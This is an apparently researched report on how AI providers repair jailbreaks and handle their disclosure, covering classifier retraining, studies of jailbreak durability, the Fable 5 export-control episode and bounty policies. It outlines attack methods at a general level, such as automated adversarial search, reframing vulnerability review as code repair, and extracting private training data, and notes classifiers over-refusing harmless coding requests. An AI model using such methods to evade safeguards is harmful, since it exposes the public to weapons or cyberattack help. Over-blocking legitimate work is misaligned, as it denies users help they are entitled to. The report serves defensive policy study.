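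Even a low rate of false alarms affects many people, because nearly all requests are harmless. If one request in 100,000 is a jailbreak attempt and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, it blocks 100 harmless requests for every real attempt. The 2025 classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, far less than an earlier prototype, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

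How long retraining takes depends largely on how much the provider cares about false alarms. In June 2026, Anthropic retrained a Fable 5 classifier against a reported jailbreak in under three weeks, but the new version blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes slower work to reduce false alarms. The company had launched the model with almost all biology questions diverted to a less capable model. Staff then spent several weeks rewriting the rules, consulting experts, producing new training data, retraining the classifier and checking that it still caught dangerous requests. In August, the new version cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%.

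The steps are the same as in the biology case, although nobody had to fix a jailbreak there. A provider in a hurry can block a whole subject and work out later which questions were harmless. Until then, people who want help understanding their lab results get worse answers.

The provider can check a new classifier by replaying old attacks and by paying people to find new ones. It can also run the classifier on live traffic and count what it flags. Anthropic tested its newest design this way for a month, from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. Careful checking alone can therefore take longer than a quick repair.

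### Retraining or replacing the model

Further refusal training changes the model itself. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) write in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A provider can update a separate classifier much more often.

Retraining the model can also have wider side effects. A classifier only decides what to block, but a model uses the same parameters to refuse a request for a weapon and to help with homework. The provider therefore has to check both that the model refuses the jailbreak and that it hasn't become worse at ordinary tasks. Refusal training is still useful because it can work where no classifier is running. But the 14% refusal rate in Anthropic's test suggests that, at least in early 2025, it was a weak defence against jailbreaks when used alone.

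Releasing a new model is slower still, and a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters much more.

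Sometimes a provider has to redesign its safeguards, not just retrain them. Anthropic's 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers, but further testing showed that judging the two separately left gaps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that judges each answer together with the request. To reduce computation, the final version screens every exchange with a simple calculation on the model's internal activity and sends only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier.

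Paid testers tried to jailbreak each version into answering eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Classifier system | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks found | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
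|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, with separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost and the low refusal rate are impressive because they let a provider leave the safeguard on without spending much or annoying many customers.

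There is weaker evidence that the final version is harder to jailbreak than the two before it. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the final version. At the previous two versions' rate of 0.9 per 100,000, they would have found fewer than two, so the difference could easily be chance. Combining the three newer systems gives a better comparison with the old one. Testers found 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts on the three, less than half the old system's rate, though the questions and the rewards changed between tests.

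Four of the 13 jailbreaks of the old system got all eight questions answered, as did one of the two jailbreaks of its first replacement. No jailbreak of the last two systems achieved this in the paid tests. However, Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools. They report none for the final version, which testers attacked for an estimated 1,736 hours. Cunningham and colleagues all worked for Anthropic, which had an interest in a good result, and they deserve credit for publishing the footnote.

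A safeguard can also reduce the harm from the jailbreaks it misses. Two attacks meant to get around the old system lowered the model's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other, so an attacker can't rely on the answers. But the gap between the two scores suggests that some attacks weaken the model much less than others, and the researchers expect attackers to look for those.

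### Old versions and open-weight copies

Providers often keep selling older versions of a model, partly because customers have built products that depend on how a particular version behaves. A fix to the newest version may not reach the older ones. The provider can put a new filter or classifier in front of every version, but refusal training changes only the version that receives it. The screening calculation in Anthropic's final design uses one particular model's internal activity, so each model presumably needs its own calculation.

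A jailbreak's success can depend heavily on the model version. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped similar prompts and tested the 11 largest groups on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. On average, the prompts succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. A business that stayed with the June version would have missed nearly all of that improvement, unless OpenAI protected it some other way.

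A provider can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute says that basic techniques can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals. Someone who wants forbidden help from it hardly needs a jailbreak. The maker can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, but must do this before release. Early results are promising.

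Open-weight models also limit how long a repair to a hosted model is useful. The institute cites estimates that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. If a repair stops people from getting a dangerous ability from a leading model, they may be able to get it from an open one within a year, though the repair still gives others time to prepare.

### How long do repairs hold?

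Published jailbreaks used to work for a long time. Ten of the 11 families that Shen and colleagues tested began circulating before OpenAI released the June version, the earliest in January. Yet the June version was hardly more resistant than the March one. The large families circulated for 208 days on average and the small ones for 42, though people may keep sharing a prompt after it stops working. By comparison, Microsoft closed the Root Core hole in about three days.

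OpenAI's fix in the November version worked against most of the exact prompts, with about 71% now succeeding less than a tenth of the time. The researchers then attached harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, to the prompts that no longer worked, and the model refused those as well. It had apparently learned to recognise the jailbreak text rather than the harmful request. This side effect is minor, because users don't need a jailbreak to ask harmless questions, but it left the fix open to variants. Automatic rewording raised the prompts' average success rate from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%, and the best prompt's from 47.7% to 85.7%. It usually took fewer than ten rewordings to find one that succeeded more often than the original prompt.

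A fix can also become less effective as jailbreaks change. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and harmless requests from early 2023, then tested it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% at the start to 5.5% by the end. They also tried retraining the detector every week on its own past decisions, without new human labels. When set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4% for an unchanged detector.

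That keeps a repair working with little effort, but it depends on jailbreaks changing slowly. A detector that learns from its own decisions can't learn from attacks it misses. The researchers also assumed that attackers weren't trying to beat the detector, but anyone who has read about a new safeguard may well try. For unfamiliar attacks, they built a second tool that tests whether a suspicious prompt can get a model to answer questions already known to be harmful. It missed more jailbreaks overall than the detector but caught some new kinds, so they suggest using it to alert human staff.

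These studies used prompts from 2023, and safeguards on some models have improved a great deal since. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, for universal jailbreaks on biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in ten minutes with a jailbreak that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the later one. Two systems are too few to show a trend, and the institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. It has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

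The better safeguards made a jailbreak harder to find, but the two jailbreaks worked about equally well once the experts had them. If the expert had published the one that took seven hours to find, readers could have used it without repeating that work, at least until the provider blocked it.

In August 2026, providers still differed in how well they blocked jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them had helped to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Some providers had evidently not blocked new combinations of old methods, the variants they could most easily have expected. Anthropic, whose safeguards are among the stronger ones, says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

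### Is a fix quick or slow?

Google thinks fixing jailbreaks is slow work. In *How we're securing the AI frontier* (October 2025), Evan Kotsovinos and Four Flynn, who run security teams at the company, asked people to report unsafe content through the feedback buttons in Google's products. They said the buttons record details that staff need for "long-term, model-wide safety training", such as which version of the model gave the answer. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* notes that jailbreaks don't qualify for the rewards Google announced at the same time.

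Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a provider can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They disagree with Google, which they quote as saying that such problems require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

The two sides are partly talking about different repairs. Google is describing changes to the model itself, which do take months, but a provider can stop a jailbreak from working before it finishes retraining the model. Peng and colleagues' results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave on this, as does Anthropic's June 2026 repair, which took weeks. Google has its own classifiers and engineers, so it could presumably do something similar.

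Google has a better case if a fix means the problem won't come back. Retraining a classifier on a few examples blocks most attacks of the same kind for a while, and then the provider has to retrain it again. Anthropic had to redesign its classifiers within about a year of describing the first ones. Deciding what to block also takes people from several fields, as the biology rules did.

A finder deciding whether to wait mostly needs to know how soon the published version would stop working. A provider that uses separate classifiers and has staff ready to retrain them could probably stop it within a few weeks, and could put a rough block in place sooner. A provider that relies on refusal training alone could take months.

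Providers don't routinely publish how long their repairs take, so it is hard to be more exact. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many of the leading companies. In its experience, these companies listen to reports, but they dispute how serious a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for the repair and don't guarantee that they will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long jailbreaks in each model take to fix, which would give the people who find them something like the patching records that researchers have for ordinary software.

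## What happened when jailbreak finders waited, and when they did not?

Providers rarely say how long they took to fix a jailbreak, so the evidence on waiting comes from a few cases with dated records. Some finders published at once, and others gave the provider weeks or months before publishing. In one case the finder told the US government, and the model was offline by the following night.

### Two attacks from 2023

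In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They had written a program that searched for jailbreaks automatically, using small open-weight models. Many of the jailbreaks it found also worked on hosted models that weren't used in the search. GPT-3.5 answered most of the harmful test requests, while Claude 2 answered only about 2%.

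The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before they published, but they mention no agreed deadline. They released the program along with the paper, arguing that the method was simple and any determined team could have found it. Will Knight reported in Wired that the companies blocked the jailbreaks in the paper but had no general defence against the method. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent Knight new jailbreaks that worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and said the team had thousands of them.

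A longer embargo would probably have achieved little. The companies could have blocked more examples in 90 days, but anyone who ran the program could still have made new ones. Holding back the program might have helped more, because the novices Culp worried about could not have rebuilt it from the paper, even though a skilled team could have, as the researchers said.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. In July 2023 they found that a short, repetitive instruction could make ChatGPT print passages from its training data, some containing people's phone numbers and email addresses. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on November 28. By then they had spent about $200 and recovered more than 10,000 passages.

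The model was printing other people's private information, not helping with a forbidden task, so this wasn't a jailbreak in the strict sense. The victims were in much the same position as Hotmail users in 2001, but worse off in one way, because nobody can delete a phone number from a trained model the way a Hotmail user could delete a message.

The researchers published the method in full after the 90 days. About a week later, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT was stopping such requests and warning users that they might be breaking its rules. OpenAI may have begun work on the block during the embargo. But the researchers pointed out that blocking an exploit doesn't remove the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorised private text. Removing it would have meant training a model differently, and 90 days is a short time for that.

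### One report to seven companies

In 2025, David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported a jailbreak that worked on most of the leading chatbots with little change in wording. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) handled the reports much as it would handle a flaw in software from several vendors. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by the first jailbreak and seven by the second.

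CERT/CC gave the companies different amounts of notice before it published on April 25. It told Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, which gave them 50 days, slightly more than its usual 45. Meta had 38 days, from March 18, and X, whose chatbot is Grok, had 17, from April 8. It isn't clear why Meta and X heard later. The difference matters when the same text works on every company's chatbot, because publication exposes the last company told as much as the first.

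The note describes each method in a few sentences and leaves out the prompts. According to the note, the jailbreaks are low in severity on their own, but their reach across so many services makes an attack more likely. The note reports no misuse.

It is much harder to tell what the companies fixed. According to the note, various affected vendors sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. But the note's entries for the seven companies include only one statement, from DeepSeek, and list the other six as having sent none. Perhaps some companies told CERT/CC about their changes informally. CERT/CC updated all seven entries on April 25, the day it published the note, so that date doesn't show when any company made changes.

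In a reply dated March 27, DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. It said the model had made up the internal details it seemed to reveal, and promised to keep improving the model's protection. The entry lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak, although the same note names DeepSeek among the affected services.

A software vendor can usually tell whether a version of a program contains a flaw, but DeepSeek seems to have accepted that the jailbreak worked and disputed what kind of problem it was. CERT Coordination Center sent one coordinated report to seven companies, but readers of the result can't tell which chatbots were safer afterwards.

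### A report with no answer

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the company behind Grok, about a universal jailbreak. The email contained screenshots of several harmful answers, including partly redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that the company had sent only an automated response.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave disclosed that the jailbreak existed but not how it worked. Cervenka and Danka, who also got automatic replies, published full details of their Hotmail and Passport flaws, and Microsoft then acted within hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider a powerful jailbreak too dangerous to post openly, because people could use it to collect dangerous information before the provider blocks it. So xAI had little reason to fear that silence would lead to full disclosure. The company may have fixed the jailbreak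 without telling anyone, or it may never have read the email.

### The public claim about Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Within days, the company faced a private report from Amazon researchers and a public claim that someone had jailbroken the model. The US government restricted access on June 12 after learning of Amazon's report, though its order gave no details of the security concern.

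Anthropic said at the launch that a bug bounty, which pays people to find flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Fable 5 also complied with none of the harmful cyberattack requests that one outside partner tried, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic aimed to make any that remained slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

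The public claim came from Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous figure known for jailbreaking AI models. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny wrote on X shortly after the launch that a method using several AI agents had got Fable 5 to give useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and the model's supposed standing instructions. There is no sign that Pliny warned Anthropic first.

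Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, partly because the classifiers keep running even when someone coaxes the model past its refusals. After examining the examples, it said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous material.

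Fable 5's safeguards may explain the answers from another model. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Users see a notice when this happens, but someone running several agents at once could miss it. If Pliny's requests about explosives went to Opus 4.8, the safeguards worked as Anthropic designed them to.

Outsiders had no good way to settle the dispute. Screenshots aren't enough to reproduce a result, and only Anthropic could search its own records. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated a bypass of the cyberattack restrictions as established. In 2001, Schneier argued for publishing working code because vendors can deny anything vaguer. Working code would have been better evidence here too, but if the claim was true, publishing the code would also have given every reader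 the jailbreak.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have changed anything in response to Pliny. On June 30 it said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was minor.

### Amazon tells Anthropic, then the government

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 soon after its release, found a way to get information from it that would be useful in a cyberattack, and promptly told Anthropic. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic and why it had run the tests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cited an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

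On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on another subject. They suggested he raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that Amazon called officials that night to share its report, and that at least five other companies called between then and Friday morning.

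Fable 5 had been public for only two days when the government heard about the method, so if Amazon found it after the launch, Anthropic had at most two days to deal with it. CERT/CC would normally have allowed 45 days before publishing. But Amazon never published its report, and telling a government in confidence is much less risky than telling the public because it doesn't help ordinary attackers.

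There are conflicting accounts of Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and wouldn't explain the threat.

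Both accounts could be largely true. Amodei argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow, which they may have taken as a refusal to fix it. But nobody could have retrained and tested a classifier by 2:30 p.m. If the deadline was what the source described, Anthropic could have met it only by switching the models off.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign person, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company therefore had to disable both models for everyone. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

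### What had Amazon found?

Anthropic had sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first programme to pay for reported flaws and now runs Luta Security. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the request looked like ordinary repair work.

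A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, and an attacker can use the same information. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic mentioned only that Fable 5 had found a few minor flaws that were already known. It later acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

To find out how much this would help an attacker, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same flaws. At least eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method gave access to routine defensive work but not to any ability unique to Mythos.

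The comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were harmless, or at least easy to get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the bypass method, because a flaw that Haiku 4.5 can exploit doesn't show what Fable 5 could do with harder code. If the same kind of request had worked on code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find, the bypass would have been much more useful to an attacker. Neither company seems to have published a test of this.

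Moussouris thought the behaviour was what a defender needs from a model and shouldn't count as a bypass. She wrote that it "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at repairing code. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and argued that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The signers had strong reasons to want a better tool for their work and knew from experience how useful it was. But Moussouris said her colleagues hadn't yet read the report, so their letter is weak evidence of how serious this particular bypass was.

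The government may also have had reasons besides the jailbreak for acting. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

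In Nolan's account, the suspicion was that the group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, which would have been the only reported misuse in the episode. But Albergotti's article, as updated on June 13, refers to access to Mythos, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Someone who already had Mythos wouldn't have needed a way around Fable's safeguards. No evidence for either version has become public.

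### Published while the model was offline

The general idea of Amazon's method became public before there was a fix. Anthropic described it in a sentence in its June 12 statement, Moussouris gave more detail soon afterwards, and by June 15 it was in a Fortune headline. The public couldn't try it on Fable 5 because the model was offline until July 1, and by then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the method.

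Switching a service off removes the danger between publication and repair, at least for that service. Microsoft had also done this in August 1999, when it took most of Hotmail offline to close a hole, and users lost their mail for part of a day. Fable 5's users lost the model for almost 19 days, and by Anthropic's count it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. According to a member of parliament, its British users included hospitals, companies and researchers. That was a great deal of disruption for a jailbreak that Haiku 4.5 could match, though it might be reasonable for a universal jailbreak that helped people make weapons.

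Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that the shutdown might discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. A company that expects a bad test report to lead to a ban has a reason to withhold it, and perhaps to avoid commissioning the tests at all.

### The controls end and Fable 5 returns

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26, the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to some American users. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these users were over 100 companies and federal agencies.

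Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The government kept the right to reimpose the controls. Fable 5 returned on July 1, and Anthropic announced its draft severity scale and a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks.

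Anthropic says that the retrained classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Press coverage, such as *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), repeated the figure. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the Center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

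That assessment is hard to reconcile with the government's order to take the old safeguards off the market. Either the Commerce Department changed its mind about the danger, or the strength of the safeguards was never the main issue.

The 99% figure also covers only the technique Amazon reported. It doesn't measure how well the classifier would do against a variant written to evade it, which an attacker who had followed the news would try.

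The fix also did not make the answers in Amazon's report harder to get. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic had found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit. The block may still be useful because it keeps people from using this method to reach Fable 5's stronger abilities, though Amazon had not shown the method unlocking them.

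Moussouris had been wrong that nobody could block the behaviour, but the extra false alarms on coding requests confirmed the warning that blocking it would have drawbacks. After the model returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms.

### Did waiting get jailbreaks fixed?

| Finder and date | Who heard before the public | Wait before publication | What the finder withheld | What the provider changed | Known misuse |
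|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, July 2023 | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic | Unknown | Nothing about the method | Blocked the published examples | None reported |
| Nasr and colleagues, November 2023 | OpenAI | 90 days | Nothing about the method | Blocked the instruction | None reported |
| Kuzsmar and Liddle, April 2025 | CERT/CC, then seven companies | 17 to 50 days after CERT/CC's notices | The prompts | Unclear | None reported |
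| Barton-Cooper, October 2025 | xAI | About ten months, then a general account | The method | Unknown | None reported |
| Pliny, June 2026 | Nobody, as far as is known | None | Unclear | Nothing announced | None found by Anthropic |
| Amazon, June 2026 | Anthropic, then the US government | Amazon didn't publish | The report | Retrained a classifier within 18 days | None shown |

Neither waiting nor publishing reliably led to a fix in these cases. There are only six, and some were much more serious than others, but the finder's influence seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the finder waited. Barton-Cooper reported what looks like the most dangerous jailbreak of the six and got an automated reply. Amazon reported one that gave access to routine work, and Anthropic built a new safeguard for it in less than three weeks.

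Those weeks are a poor guide to how long Anthropic would normally take, because its most advanced models were off the market and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Without the order, it might not have blocked the method at all, since it regarded the behaviour as a borderline case that posed little danger.

The lack of known misuse is only mildly reassuring, because people do misuse jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use them and that Russian cybercriminals have used them in attacks. They don't cite any reports that either group used one of the six in the table. People may notice something odd if an intruder has read their email, but the victim of a cyberattack has no way of knowing that a jailbroken model helped to plan it.

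Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, partly to look for new jailbreaks, and then deletes nearly all of them. Three days after the launch, those records covered all use of the model. If someone reports a jailbreak that attackers have been using for six months, Anthropic can check only the last month of that use.

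## Where can someone report a jailbreak, and on what terms?

People who find a jailbreak can give the provider time to fix it only if the provider will take their report. xAI sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply about the Grok jailbreak. Most of the AI companies whose policies mention jailbreaks refuse reports of them, and the two that pay for biology jailbreaks require silence in return.

### How many companies take reports?

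In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They took the names from lists by the market research firm Gartner, then looked for each company's policy on its website, through web searches and on platforms such as HackerOne, which run bug bounties for other companies.

The researchers found no way to report a flaw at 96 of the companies, or 36%. Another 40% paid for reports, 16% had rules for reporting but no rewards, and 8% gave only a contact address. Among companies that build models, only 8% had no reporting channel.

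A company with a reporting channel may still refuse reports of jailbreaks. Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often those policies accepted or ruled out each kind of flaw, including prompt injection and model extraction. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them. Model extraction means stealing a model, for example by using its answers to copy its behaviour.

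| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that rule it out | Share that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |

The figure for jailbreaks would rise to 45% if two more companies accepted them, so it is only a rough guide. A company that doesn't mention AI may accept such reports in practice. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed a prompt injection flaw that its policy doesn't cover. Still, the gap between jailbreaks and model extraction is so wide that it is unlikely to be an accident. Companies seem most willing to accept reports of flaws that hurt them or their customers. A flaw like Root Core's would qualify under every policy that mentions access to data.

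The companies gave several reasons for turning down reports of AI flaws. Eight said the flaws had too little demonstrable effect on security, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five, including Meta, said they couldn't reproduce such flaws reliably, and two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't fix them directly. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

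Google is right about the session, but most of the danger is to people outside it. The practical objections are weaker. OpenAI accepts reports of attacks that hijack another user's AI agent if they work at least half the time, and a company could set a similar threshold for jailbreaks. A report can also be useful even if it leads to only a partial fix.

### What do the leading providers accept?

OpenAI runs a public bounty for safety problems, but jailbreaks don't qualify. When it announced the bounty in March, OpenAI (2026) gave examples of jailbreaks it didn't want reported, such as one that makes a model use rude language or repeat something anyone could find with a search engine. If the bounty accepted every jailbreak, staff would probably have to sort through many reports like these.

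OpenAI has a separate private programme for biology. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, offered $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak got answers to all five of its biology questions. The jailbreak had to work from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward, added GPT-5.6 and made the programme ongoing. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. In the April round, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

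A universal biology jailbreak can earn $50,000, which is more than most serious flaws in OpenAI's software earn. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, explains that OpenAI pays a base of at most $30,000 for an ordinary critical flaw in ChatGPT and reserves the $172,000 payment for exceptional cases.

Anthropic has several routes for reporting jailbreaks, with very different terms. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic asked researchers to find universal jailbreaks in classifiers it hadn't yet released. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that people in Anthropic's programme on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons can't disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent.

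Anthropic set up a newer, much more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the government's export controls. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other companies whose models have the same problem, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

People can also email jailbreaks to Anthropic. In its May 2026 policy for software flaws, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from the bounty for those flaws but asks people to send them to a separate address, with enough detail for staff to reproduce them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem when they write that someone outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a weapons jailbreak. But Anthropic doesn't say what happens to these emails. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, and it isn't clear whether that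 includes jailbreaks.

Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by October 2025, SecurityWeek reports, but it doesn't pay for jailbreaks and relies on its feedback buttons for those. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could mark an answer as unsafe but couldn't describe the method that had produced it. Google sent no acknowledgement and gave them no way to track the report. Google also has a form for reporting illegal content, where it warns that it may take no action. The feedback buttons are a poor way to report a universal jailbreak, because staff need to know the method to block it elsewhere, though they may be adequate for an occasional bad answer.

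Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. SpaceXAI tells people to send model problems to a safety address, and Barton-Cooper sent the Grok report there in October 2025. Microsoft could explain that Danka's message about Passport had gone to the wrong inbox, but SpaceXAI could not say the same of the Grok report, because it had chosen the address itself.

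| Route | Who can use it | Reward | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | $50,000 | No |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Researchers whom Anthropic accepts | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anyone | None | Yes, once they settle the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic's email address | Anyone | None promised | Unclear |
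| Google's feedback buttons | Any user | None | No terms given |
| SpaceXAI's email address | Anyone | None promised | No terms given |

### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

The provider that receives a report usually also grades it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that providers often use scoring rules that outsiders can't see. The same jailbreak may be rated very serious at one company and barely matter at another. Companies also like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to underrate a successful jailbreak.

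Governments and providers can disagree about severity too, as they did over Fable 5. Two weeks after the export controls began, CNAS wrote that the exact severity of the jailbreak was still in dispute. Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale partly so that companies and governments could discuss such cases in the same terms. It worked on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

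The scale's four axes are capability gain over existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. The top score for capability gain is for expert-level work or work that greatly speeds experts up. The score is lower if an expert has to pick the usable answers out of many bad ones. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Ease of weaponization accounts for the attacker's skill with language models, while skill at cyberattacks counts under capability gain.

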